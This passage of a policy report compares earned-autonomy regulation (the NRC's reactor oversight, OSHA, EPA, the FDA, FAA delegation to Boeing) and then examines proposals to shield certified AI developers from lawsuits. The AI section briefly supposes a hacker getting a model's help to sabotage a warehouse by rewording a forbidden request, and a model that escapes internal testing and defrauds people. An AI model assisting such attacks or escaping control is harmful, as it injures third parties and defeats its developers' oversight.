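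The NRC then looks up the combination of colors in a published table called the Action Matrix. In simplified form, it works like this:

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee Response | Every result is green | Baseline inspection only |
| 2. Regulatory Response | One or two white results | Adds an inspection, run by the regional office |
| 3. Degraded Performance | One yellow result, or several white ones in the same area | Adds a broader inspection, run by the regional office |
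| 4. Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | One red result, several yellow ones, or a degraded area that the owner does not fix | Involves headquarters and inspects the whole plant in depth |
| 5. Unacceptable Performance | The NRC concludes that the owner cannot run the plant safely | Does not let the reactor operate |

Column 1 is called the "Licensee Response" column because the licensee, the company that holds the reactor's operating license, mostly fixes minor problems itself. The NRC publishes each reactor's column on its website and holds a public meeting about every plant after each annual assessment (NRC, 2017). Officials can depart from the table, but they must treat this as a formal deviation.

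### Arkansas Nuclear One, 2013 to 2018

Arkansas Nuclear One, a two-reactor plant, moved most of the way across the table and back. In March 2013, during a refueling shutdown, a temporary crane collapsed and dropped a generator part weighing more than 500 tons, killing one worker and injuring eight. The accident also cut off one reactor's outside power supply and caused the other to shut down.

In mid-2014 the NRC gave each reactor a yellow finding because the plant's operator, Entergy, had not made sure the crane was safe. That put both reactors in column 3. Early in 2015 the NRC gave each a second yellow finding for weaknesses in the plant's flood protection, which the accident had helped expose. In March it moved both reactors to column 4.

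A large inspection team examined the plant in early 2016, and Entergy formally committed to a long list of improvements. NRC inspectors then returned repeatedly to check that it had carried them out. In June 2018 the agency moved both reactors back to column 1.

Entergy could not recover its status just by waiting or promising to improve. But the NRC took more than a year to assign the crane accident a color rating, because it has to investigate a finding, estimate the risk and hear the owner's objections before it decides. As a result, the quarterly ratings were less current than they looked.

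### Where the nuclear ratings fall short

The worst failure of the ratings came early, in March 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The plant's indicators had all been green, and the resident inspectors had not found the damage. The NRC kept the reactor shut until 2004 and put it under a special process for plants with serious problems.

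The indicators did not measure corrosion in that part of the reactor. They mostly record events, such as shutdowns and equipment failures, so they may stay green until a hidden defect is very dangerous. On-site inspectors will also miss the defect if none of them looks in the right place.

Nearly every reactor now gets the best rating, column 1. In 2022, 87 of 93 reactors were in column 1 and the other six were in column 2, according to GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants*. The industry's trade body, NEI, regards this as a mark of success. Its 2020 paper, *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, charts the share of reactors in column 1 alongside the industry's own performance measures. Plants may well have become safer, but a rating that 94 percent of reactors receive cannot distinguish the excellent ones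 from the adequate ones. The NRC can accept this limitation because it does not use the best rating to decide which plants it can stop inspecting.

*Reactor Performance* (2024), published by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, provides a longer record for testing the ratings. It lists every reactor's column for each quarter from the end of 2000 to the end of 2023. These data can show how long plants stay in each column, but not whether the columns predict disasters, because no US reactor had one in those years.

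### Evidence, loss of status and permanent checks

The FAA was judging a new design, while the NRC was watching old reactors that change slowly. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from the crashes alone that the NRC is the better regulator, but their rules can still be compared.

| | FAA and Boeing | NRC and nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence | Mostly Boeing employees acting for the FAA, which reviews some of their work | Plant owners report indicators, while NRC inspectors check them and make their own findings |
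| How a firm loses status | FAA officials decide case by case | A published table sets the normal response to each combination of results |
| How it regains status | FAA officials decide, with no set criteria as of October 2024 | The owner fixes the problems and NRC inspectors confirm it |
| What continues whatever the firm's status | Factory inspections, audits and FAA approval of each new type of aircraft | Baseline inspections, resident inspectors and quarterly reports |

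The NRC's process is a limited form of earned autonomy, because good plants get less oversight than bad ones but never less than a baseline. If the NRC overrates a plant, its inspectors are still at the plant and may discover the mistake. When the FAA delegated the MCAS documents, it lost much of its chance to discover that it had trusted Boeing too much.

This safeguard takes a baseline of 2,500 hours of labor a year at each plant, or more than 300 working days, which is many times the time OSHA devotes to a visit to a VPP site. The NRC can afford this partly because it oversees fewer than 100 reactors, whose owners pay fees that cover much of its costs. An agency that oversees a handful of large companies could do something similar if it had the money and could hire the experts.

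The NRC can also threaten removal more credibly. It can keep one reactor shut while the others supply power, and it can take a series of smaller steps first. OSHA, by contrast, normally invites a failing VPP site to withdraw. The FAA could in theory revoke Boeing's whole ODA, but about 45 staff could not take over the work of 1,500 representatives, and airlines have only one other major supplier of large jets. Boeing could reasonably assume that the FAA would never do it. The FAA could more credibly threaten to take back one power over one model, because it could do that work itself.

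The NRC's table also makes leniency visible, because an official who wants to go easy on a plant in column 3 has to justify departing from published rules. FAA managers who gave Boeing more of the MAX work didn't have to do that. But a table like this needs results that officials can grade, and nobody had comparable data on how a new system like MCAS would behave with real pilots and a broken sensor.

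The strength of baseline oversight depends on what the government wants. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to modernize its rules. In September 2026 the agency proposed a broad overhaul of licensing and oversight for both existing and new reactors, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The agency said it wanted to remove outdated requirements and base more of its rules on risk.

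The NRC has also "rebaselined" the Reactor Oversight Process, according to a letter to its chairman from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The committee supports efficient, risk-based regulation but questions whether the agency has properly assessed the combined effect of changes covering 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. It gave the NRC 15 days to list every oversight process it had changed or expected to change, and to justify each change.

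Reactors earned 25 years of mostly green ratings under a heavy NRC inspection program, so those ratings cannot show how plants would perform under a lighter one. There may still be good reasons to inspect reactors less, but cutting baseline inspections would affect every plant at once, including any whose problems the ratings have missed.

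## What separated the designs that worked from those that failed

A regulator could call an earned autonomy program a success because it lasted, because it chose good firms, because it made firms behave better, or because it freed inspectors for other work without causing extra harm. The American programs rank differently on each measure. VPP has lasted longest, but there is no good evidence that it prevents injuries. The FAA's delegation to Boeing saved the agency the most work but let a fatal design flaw through.

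### Four kinds of success

Survival is the easiest sign of success to measure. VPP has run for 44 years and the NRC's reactor process for 26, and Boeing still holds its delegated powers. EPA closed Performance Track after almost nine years, and FDA ended the precertification pilot after five.

But survival is a poor guide to a program's quality. Neither Performance Track nor VPP could show that it had improved its members, and the same administration oversaw the agencies that ran them, EPA and OSHA. EPA published the notice ending Performance Track on 14 May 2009, while OSHA kept VPP going even after GAO issued a critical audit of it six days later.

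OSHA's program, which outlasted EPA's, was also no more selective. EPA accepted 75 percent of applications, while Coglianese and Nash report approval rates of 83 to 99 percent in the four of OSHA's ten regions that kept records for most years. A high approval rate may only mean that weak sites don't apply. OSHA's test was better than EPA's because it compared each site's injury rate with its industry's average, but the sites supplied their own injury rates. In almost 80 percent of the cases GAO reviewed, OSHA's regional staff had not obtained the approval they needed to see the medical records behind those rates.

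Nobody has shown that any of these programs made firms behave better. EPA's final report on Performance Track credited members with saving 2.87 billion gallons of water and eliminating 68,146 tons of hazardous waste, but the agency never established how much of this they would have done without the program. Only the study of English foundation trusts followed members and non-members for years, and it found that foundation status itself made little difference.

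The programs rank differently again on how much they freed regulators' resources. The FAA freed the most by handing Boeing most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, but that arrangement also ranked worst on harm. The NRC frees relatively little because it keeps inspectors at every plant. Performance Track probably took more EPA effort than it saved. Its budget reached $4.7 million, or around $8,600 a year for each of the 547 facilities it had at the end, and skipping some routine inspections is unlikely to have saved that much.

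### The programs compared

| | OSHA's VPP | EPA's Performance Track | FDA's precertification pilot | FAA delegation to Boeing | NRC's reactor process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A general clause in the 1970 law that created OSHA | Administrative action, with no law of its own | Existing powers, which FDA found inadequate | Federal law allows delegation, and Congress tightened it in 2020 | Licensing powers over every reactor |
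| Measured outcomes | Low injury rates, which are also an entry requirement | Members' own reports of savings and reductions | Decisions on mock applications | An excellent airline safety record, then 346 deaths | Mostly green ratings and no disaster, though disasters are too rare to test the ratings |
| Evidence not supplied by the firm | Visits by appointment every few years, plus complaints | Enforcement databases, and visits to under a third of members | FDA's own appraisals, which relied on what companies volunteered | FAA review of some of the work | About 2,500 inspection hours a year at a large plant |
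| Baseline oversight that remained | Inspections after deaths and complaints | All pollution limits, with low priority for routine inspections | Ordinary review of every real product | FAA approval of each design, with about 45 staff overseeing 1,500 representatives | All of it |
| Revocation in practice | 22 terminations by 2013, plus withdrawals under pressure | 82 facilities removed or not renewed | Never tested | FAA took back final checks on two models, after problems emerged | Two Arkansas reactors took four years to regain the top rating |
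| Evaluation against non-members | None that is reliable | Small comparisons that showed no clear lead | None | Alternating weeks, for final checks only | Impossible, because every reactor takes part |

FDA's change control plans are not in the table because they do not reward a company for its record.

### Which differences mattered

Almost any explanation can fit five cases that differ in six ways. The programs also covered different industries and had different requirements. Changes within a single program are more useful evidence because the agency and the industry stayed the same.

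OSHA followed up deaths more reliably once it had tightened its procedure, and EPA found fewer bad management systems once it required independent assessments. From 2000 to 2006, OSHA loosened its reviews instead, letting two regions check only one or two of the four parts of a site's safety system. GAO estimated that almost 10 percent of sites got one of these shortened reviews. OSHA gave them up because the parts depend on each other, so a partial check missed too much. These cases suggest that outside evidence and written procedures help a regulator notice problems and respond to them, but they don't show that anyone was safer as a result.

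The case for baseline oversight is based on studying individual failures, such as the FAA's decision to delegate the safety documents for MCAS. But resident inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, so even heavy oversight only improves the odds of catching a mistake.

FDA said it stopped because it lacked legal authority. That explains little else, since OSHA's VPP has survived without a law of its own. The difference is probably what each agency wanted to waive. OSHA already chooses which workplaces to inspect routinely, so it needs little new law to skip some, but FDA cannot choose to stop reviewing devices that Congress told it to review.

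Politics explains Performance Track's closure at least as well as design does, since the program's weaknesses were public well before the administration changed. Having a members' association probably doesn't explain why VPP survived, because Performance Track's members had one too, which Coglianese and Nash say they modelled on VPP's. But VPP was older, covered far more workers and was less closely identified with one president. If the 2008 election had gone the other way, Performance Track might well have continued with the same flaws.

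So design has a clearer link to whether a program did harm, or could detect it, than to whether the program survived. Four conditions have reasonable support:

- The regulator regularly gets evidence that the firm does not control.
- Enough oversight continues at trusted firms to reveal that the regulator has trusted the wrong one.
- The regulator can afford to take the status away, which is easier when it can do so in small steps.
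- The reward matches the evidence. A low injury rate can justify fewer visits to a factory, but it can't show that a new aircraft or a new diagnostic program is safe.

The evidence for the last condition comes mainly from FDA and Boeing, and neither case was an experiment.

### Harrington's two groups

These conditions leave open how much oversight a trusted firm needs. An economic model that Winston Harrington published in 1988 helps answer this, although he built it to explain why most firms seemed to comply with environmental rules when agencies seldom punished violations and fines were small. In an average year, Connecticut officials recorded about 800 violations and imposed penalties in only 21 cases, at an average of $221, according to *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of the research (Heyes 2000).

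In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. It rarely inspects the trusted group and fines its members lightly or not at all, while it inspects the strict group more often and fines it more heavily. A trusted firm caught in a violation moves to the strict group, and a firm that passes an inspection there has a chance of moving back. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) call the groups cooperative and non-cooperative, and point out that firms will work to be in the cooperative group because enforcement is expensive for them.

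Firms in the model do whatever costs them least over time. Those with very low compliance costs always comply, and those with very high costs never do. The firms in between comply in the strict group because that is how they get out of it. They violate in the trusted group, which the regulator watches least, because they will probably get away with it.

The regulator could not remove this defect by choosing better settings. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that the cheapest version of Harrington's scheme never fines trusted firms. The regulator tolerates their violations because this leniency makes firms in the strict group want to return to the trusted group. The scheme achieves a decent average rate of compliance with few inspections. But Friesen finds that sorting firms this way saves nothing if the regulator wants every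 firm to comply all the time.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students playing for money. In one version, compliance cost 200 points a round. Players in the lenient group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50. Players in the strict group faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300, so cheating there cost an average of 150, less than complying. The model still predicts that players in the strict group will comply, because passing an inspection gave them a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group.

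The students complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group and 11 percent in the lenient one. The model predicts 100 percent and zero, so the students responded in the predicted direction, but less sharply. Their behavior in a 45-minute session is weak evidence of how large companies would behave.

The field evidence is stronger for punishing bad records than for rewarding good ones. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies the EPA's air pollution enforcement, which gives repeat offenders higher fines and a high-priority label. It estimates that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher for the same total fines. That figure comes from a statistical model of how plants decide to invest, not from a trial. The finding supports a system like the NRC's table, which adds oversight as results get worse, more than it supports reducing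 oversight of the best firms.

Harrington's puzzle has other possible answers. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, suggest that agencies overlook violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Some of the compliance may also not have been real. Agencies generally count a firm as compliant unless they have shown that it isn't, and Heyes cites a 1979 federal estimate that only 3 percent of the air pollution sources listed as fully compliant actually were.

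### A worked example

Real programs offer publicity, simpler paperwork and other benefits as well as lighter enforcement. The example below extends Harrington's model by giving trusted firms a benefit in every period. It also sets a more demanding goal, which is that every firm complies. The numbers are invented and could stand for thousands of dollars:

- Complying costs a firm 10 a period.
- The fine for a violation is 20.
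- Trusted status is worth 8 a period.
- A cost that falls one period later counts for 95 percent as much, so the discount factor is 0.95.
- The regulator inspects 40 percent of distrusted firms each period, and a firm regains trust after one clean inspection.

Suppose first that the regulator has no trusted group and inspects everyone at the same rate. A firm that cheats saves 10 and risks a fine of 20, so it will comply only if the chance of inspection is at least 10 ÷ 20, or 50 percent.

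Now add the trusted group. A trusted firm that always complies pays 10 and gets back 8, a net cost of 2 a period. Its lifetime cost is:

T = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 40

A distrusted firm that complies pays the full 10. It then has a 40 percent chance of becoming trusted and a 60 percent chance of staying where it is:

D = 10 + 0.95 × (0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × D)

D = 25.2 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 58.6

Losing trust therefore costs the firm 18.6, or 17.7 after discounting, because the loss starts in the next period. A trusted firm caught cheating loses that as well as the 20 fine, a total of 37.7. It will comply if the chance of inspection is at least:

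10 ÷ 37.7 ≈ 0.27

The regulator can inspect trusted firms about 27 percent of the time instead of 50 percent and still keep them honest. Distrusted firms comply too, since cheating would save them 10 but cost them an average of 0.4 × 37.7, or about 15. Once every firm has earned trust, the regulator needs only a little over half as many inspections as before.

The regulator can inspect fewer firms only because firms value trusted status. If the status were worth nothing, a firm that always complied would pay the same in either group and would not mind losing it. The regulator would then have to inspect half of all firms again, as Friesen's result implies.

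If the regulator relaxes too much and inspects only 10 percent of trusted firms, cheating saves a firm 10 and risks an average loss of 3.8, so trusted firms cheat. The average loss rises to 4.9 for a firm that plans to keep cheating, because it values its trusted status more, but that is still well below 10. A cheating firm stays trusted for an average of ten periods before inspectors catch it, then needs an average of two and a half to regain its status. At any time, about 80 of every 100 firms are trusted and cheating, while the other 20 are distrusted and complying.

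Each period the inspectors would visit about eight firms from each group, finding a violation at every trusted firm they visited and none at the distrusted ones. With even a few random inspections of trusted firms, the regulator would quickly learn that something was wrong. If it had stopped inspecting them altogether, it would see only a long list of members in good standing.

The 27 percent figure is also sensitive to how well the regulator runs the program. The table changes one assumption at a time.

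| Change to the example | Inspection rate the trusted group needs |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Trusted status is worth 4 instead of 8 | 35% |
| The regulator revokes trust for only half the violations it finds | 35% |
| Trusted firms pay half the normal fine | 36% |
| Firms count next period's costs at half their value | 39% |

Performance Track looks weak by this standard because its regulatory benefits were worth little to most members. VPP's weakness was that OSHA was reluctant to revoke membership. The row on fines matches a warning in *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025). The paper argues that when deterrence is already weak, reducing penalties for companies with compliance programs can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable.

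The last row depends on the firm rather than the regulator. Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* lists three conditions for cooperation. Firms must care enough about future dealings with the regulator to give up a quick gain, the enforcement strategy must both punish and forgive, and institutions must provide suitable penalties. A company close to bankruptcy, or racing a rival to release a product, may not care much about its standing with the regulator in two years.

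"Inspection" in the example means any way of getting caught. A worker who can safely complain to the regulator raises the odds of detection without adding to the inspectors' workload. This is one reason the checks that OSHA kept at VPP sites may matter more than the routine inspections it gave up.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that an inspector always recognises a violation. Heyes describes how firms can make violations harder to detect, for example by setting up clean but useless areas of a plant for inspectors to sample. If inspectors missed half of all violations in the worked example, uniform inspection would have to cover every firm in every period. If the regulator instead gave some firms trusted status, it would still need to inspect trusted and other firms alike about 63 percent of the time, so trusted firms would get no lighter treatment. Heyes suggests that regulators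 should often make fewer but more thorough inspections, because frequent ones give firms more reason to invest in hiding violations.

Inspectors can also fail an innocent firm by mistake. Some versions of the model add a third group, for repeat offenders, that a firm can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can cut violations dramatically, but that if inspectors sometimes make this mistake, every firm eventually ends up in that group. A regulator that makes revocation permanent therefore needs to be very sure of its evidence.

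The model also assumes that punishing a firm takes no effort or resources. In practice the regulator has to investigate, argue and often go to court. William Reilly, who headed EPA under the first President Bush, said that companies and others contested four out of five of his decisions there. Shimshack and Ward (2018) point out that maintaining a threat takes few resources against firms that rarely offend, because the regulator seldom has to carry it out, and many against frequent offenders. This supports earned autonomy when the trusted firms really do comply. But a threat is weak if the regulator could not realistically carry it out even once, as the FAA could not with Boeing's whole delegation.

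In the model, the regulator knows each firm's compliance costs, which real regulators do not, and firms care only about money. Heyes cites research suggesting that some firms report honestly whatever the incentives, and that heavy-handed enforcement can make people less willing to do the right thing unprompted. If many firms are like this, the regulator could inspect them less than the example suggests. It would still have to identify them, and firms that only look honest would also have good reason to apply.

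The model's most serious omission is the size of the harm. In the model, violations are interchangeable, so a regulator that trusts the wrong firm can catch it later, collect the fine and start again. This fairly describes late paperwork and perhaps small leaks. Friesen expects regulators to aim for nearly full compliance where toxic substances are involved, and Harrington's scheme offers no saving at that level of compliance. Where one violation could kill hundreds of people, the regulator may also learn of its mistake too late for revocation to help.

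## Proposals to give certified AI developers protection from lawsuits

Government agencies carry out few routine inspections of AI developers, so they have little to waive as a reward. Some proposals instead offer developers protection from lawsuits and leave the checking to private certifiers. California considered this approach in 2025 but dropped the protection before passing a law in September 2026.

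### Ball's proposal

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the idea in detail. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored California's bill. His proposal concerns tort claims, in which someone sues over an injury or loss caused by another's wrongful act. It works like this:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private certifiers. They must show technical skill and independence from the AI industry.
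2. Each certifier publishes its own safety and security standards. These should demand more than the reasonable care the law already expects.
3. A developer that wants protection chooses a certifier, which checks that it meets the standards and audits it once a year.
4. While the developer is certified, people cannot sue it in tort for harm that a user causes by misusing its models.
5. The certifier can withdraw this protection if the developer stops complying. The protection also fails if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
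6. The commission audits the certifiers, decides whether to renew their licenses, and can revoke the license of one that behaves negligently.

The safe harbor would cover a developer whose customer used a model to commit fraud, but not one whose model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people by itself. It also would not affect claims under civil rights or consumer protection statutes.

Ball argues that AI is becoming a basic technology, like electricity or the telephone. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks intelligence has so many possible misuses that no developer could pay for them all. He also expects people to sue whichever company has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built partly on an Anthropic model. If a business used Manus in a way that hurt someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, even if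 it had contributed little to the harm. And if the rules came from lawsuits, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first AI safety standards, in whatever order cases reached them.

Ball offers weaker versions for legislators who find a full safe harbor too generous. The protection could stop at a certain number of deaths or at $500 million in property damage. Or it could be a rebuttable presumption, meaning the court assumes the developer took reasonable care until the injured person proves otherwise. He accepts that some companies might not join for weaker protection.

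### Stopping certifiers from competing to be lenient

Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost and on methods of checking, but developers might pick the least demanding one. His main safeguard is that if the commission revokes a certifier's license, every developer it certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with a lax reputation.

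The threat of revoking a certifier's license works only if developers believe the commission would carry it out. Suppose the protection is worth $20 million a year to a developer, a lenient certifier would save it $1 million a year, and it would lose a year's protection if its certifier's license were revoked. The developer will then prefer a stricter certifier only if it thinks the lenient one is at least five percentage points more likely to lose its license that year. Developers might well expect a smaller difference, at least until the commission has revoked a license.

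A popular certifier would also be the hardest for officials to punish. If a lenient certifier attracted most of the large developers, revoking its license would expose most of the industry to lawsuits because of the certifier's failure. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct. But the FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that regulators rarely sanction a firm that so much depends on. Smaller steps, such as suspending a certifier's right to take new clients, would be easier to use.

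The idea of competing private regulators comes largely from *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In the passages that Ball quotes, the government licenses several regulators in each field. Companies can compare the regulators' cost and efficiency and switch between them, but they "must choose a regulator". Ball made joining voluntary, so he needed a reward to attract developers, and much of the later argument has been about that reward.

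### What happened to California's SB 813

An early version of California's bill offered companies much more protection than Ball's proposal did. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the March 2025 text, describes a nearly complete immunity. If a private body had certified an AI model or application, defendants would be immune from claims for personal injury or property damage unless their misconduct was intentional. The immunity applied to more than misuse by customers, and it also covered companies that used certified AI in their own products.

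The state's attorney general would have designated the certifiers for three years at a time but could not have changed their plans for certifying AI. The certifiers would have audited their own independence.

At the committee's hearing in April 2025, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. He also agreed that certifiers would assess specific models and applications instead of companies. Ball had argued for assessing companies, saying that models change almost weekly and that a company's research practices and internal processes matter too.

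The bill stalled that year, and Fathom planned to bring back a version with a different kind of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). By January 2026 the certifiers had become independent verification organizations (IVOs), and the summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed a presumption among the bill's provisions. By June the bill proposed a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for basic legal compliance and one for advanced safety. Legislators removed the commission and the standards on 24 August, according to a letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group.

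Governor Gavin Newsom signed the pared-down bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors gain and lose IVO status. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

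The clause about lawsuits may change very little. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the 2025 immunity, had pointed out that a company could already tell a court that it followed good safety standards. The Business Software Alliance is more worried about the clause because companies may feel they have to buy audits in case someone sues them. It also complains that the law does not specify who "identifies" a standard or how.

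### Bills in other states

Ohio's House Bill 628, introduced in December 2025, still offers real protection. The attorney general would license each IVO to verify particular risks, and companies would get a presumption against liability for those risks (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). The bill went to a House committee in February 2026, the last formal step listed in FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations*. Hadfield testified to the committee in favour of the bill in March, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*.

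Other states have been more tentative:

- Virginia's Virginia General Assembly's *SENATE BILL NO. 384* (2026) began as a plan for IVOs under the state's technology agency. The enacted version, *CHAPTER 426*, only ordered a study of whether to create such a system, with a report due by 1 November 2026.
- Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 sets up a pilot in which the state can approve up to five verifiers, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). They will check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. An earlier version also proposed a safe harbor from some claims under the state's privacy and unfair trade laws. The governor signed the bill on 27 May 2026, as the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026) reports.
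- A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license IVOs and create a council to advise on them.

At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory instead of rewarding companies that volunteer for it.

### Suing a certified developer

Suppose a hacker with little skill uses an AI model to break into the controls of a cold-storage warehouse in Ohio and turns off the cooling. Food worth $400,000 spoils. The police never find the hacker, so the warehouse's owner sues the model's developer. The hacker had gotten the model's help just by rewording a forbidden request, a weakness the developer's testers had carelessly missed.

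If the developer is uncertified, the owner has to show that the developer probably failed to take reasonable care and that this failure probably caused the loss. Even this is not easy, because the developer will blame the hacker and courts have not settled how far AI developers are responsible for what their users do. But a jury that is 60 percent sure of the owner's case can find for the owner.

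Suppose Ohio has passed its bill and the developer is certified. The presumption applies only if an IVO licensed to verify protection against cyberattacks had already verified the model when the cooling failed. If the IVO was licensed only for biological weapons risk, the owner can sue as before.

If the presumption does apply, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* requires the owner to prove that the developer's conduct fell within a short list and caused the loss. The list includes reckless or intentional misconduct, misleading the IVO, hiding a known weakness from it and ignoring a fix it had ordered. The owner must prove both points by "clear and convincing evidence". Courts put no exact number on that standard, but being 60 percent sure would not be enough.

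Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. The testers did not know about the weakness, so they hid nothing, and the owner will probably lose. If they had known and kept quiet, the owner could win, but would need to find out what the developer had told its IVO. The bill lets IVOs leave trade secrets and security details out of their annual reports, so the owner would probably need a court order to see the relevant records.

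The same careless but honest developer would fare quite differently under each version of the idea.

| Rule | Can the owner win? |
|---|---|
| No certificate | Yes, by showing that the developer was probably careless and that this probably caused the loss |
| Ball's full safe harbor | Only if the carelessness was gross |
| California's bill, March 2025 | No, because the developer did not intend the harm |
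| California's bill, as amended in April 2025 | Yes, if the owner's evidence overcomes the presumption of due care |
| Ohio's bill | Only with clear and convincing proof of something on the list, such as recklessness |
| California's law, September 2026 | Yes, although the developer can use its audit as evidence |

### Who pays for the loss

Under the stronger versions, the warehouse owner bears a loss that a negligent company helped cause. The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave a worse example. A company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the March 2025 text, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The committee also warned that companies using certified AI would have a reason not to look for dangers, since dangers they did not know about could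 not be used to show intent. Ball's version would handle both problems better, because it protects only developers, and only when others misuse their AI.

Ball addresses the general point that lawsuits are a poor way to compensate people. Only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program compensates injured people, while Ball's proposal would take away victims' claims without creating a fund to pay them. A legislature could fix this by making certified developers pay into a fund, though that would reduce the value of the protection they receive.

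The comparison with phone companies is also weaker than it looks, because a phone company can do little to stop a caller from lying, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for users who keep making them. Ball lists both among the jobs for which only a developer can take the main responsibility. He would rely on certifiers to make sure developers did these jobs, so his case depends on the certifiers doing that well.

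### Certifiers who need their clients

A certifier that depends on fees from developers has a reason to please them. The California Senate Judiciary Committee called this an inherent conflict of interest and predicted a race to the bottom, though it was reasoning from incentives and had no data on how such certifiers behave. The concern is especially serious in an industry with so few large companies. A certifier with four clients who pay equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

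California's law allows IVOs to charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but forbids fees that depend on the result. A developer therefore cannot arrange to pay only if it passes, but if it is disappointed with the result, it can still hire a different IVO the next year. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many of them come from the industry, and keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards. These rules would address personal loyalties, but certifiers would still depend on AI companies for repeat business.

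Pooled funding would address that need more directly. In a June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic suggested paying evaluators with government money or a shared fund, so that none depends on a particular developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Pooled funding would work even better if the regulator also assigned evaluators to companies, although developers could then no longer shop around for evaluators, which Ball and Hadfield want them to be able to do.

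Ohio's bill has some stricter protections. The attorney general must revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified causes a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, although the attorney general can first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. This gives IVOs a strong reason to check models carefully, but also a reason to deny that a model caused the harm when their evidence would be most useful to the victim.

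The bill is weaker on changes to an IVO's own rules. An IVO can put changes into effect as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who has six months to reject them. Companies could therefore get protection for months under standards that the state later finds inadequate.

Fathom's own position adds to the suspicion because it sponsored California's bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers and estimated that only a handful of organisations would qualify. Opponents doubted that any existing organisation except perhaps Fathom could qualify. This is a reason to have someone other than Fathom write the rules on conflicts of interest, though it doesn't show that the policy is bad.

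### Standards that do not yet exist

Even an honest certifier needs standards to measure developers against. In 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups said that the business of auditing AI was "virtually non-existent" and that there were no comprehensive standards for the audits or the auditors. The Business Software Alliance made a similar complaint about the final California bill, which set no minimum experience for IVOs and did not require anyone to validate their methods independently. The group prefers international standards, and notes that one international committee has already published more than 20 related to AI.

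These are industry groups with an interest in avoiding audits, but some supporters of the idea are cautious too. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* generally welcomed the bill, but warned against deciding too early what standards to expect and who should certify that companies meet them.

Ball answers that competition will produce the standards. Certifiers can try different methods, including using AI to write tests and monitor companies, and legislators can set targets later, when they have data on actual harms. This is a good reason to let several organisations start work, but a poor reason to let their first certificates protect developers from lawsuits. If nobody yet knows which methods work, some certificates will go to unsafe developers. California's law suits this stage better, since it lets auditors develop their methods while courts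 remain free to ignore a worthless audit.

OpenAI would probably benefit from a liability shield, but has said publicly that it does not want a complete one. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, argues that developers should stay answerable when their models do serious damage, and opposes "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". It supports compulsory annual audits by independent third parties, and calls for a federal body to certify the organisations that carry out separate technical assessments. The word "blanket" leaves room for narrower protection, such as Ohio's presumption. Still, OpenAI's position weakens the claim that developers will accept outside checks only in return for immunity.

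### Whether certification counts as earned autonomy

Ball's proposal has all four parts of an earned autonomy program, from entry criteria to revocation. Its annual audits are more frequent than OSHA's visits to established VPP sites. Ohio's bill also provides for continued monitoring, and requires an IVO to withdraw verification from a company that stops cooperating or ignores its own safety policies.

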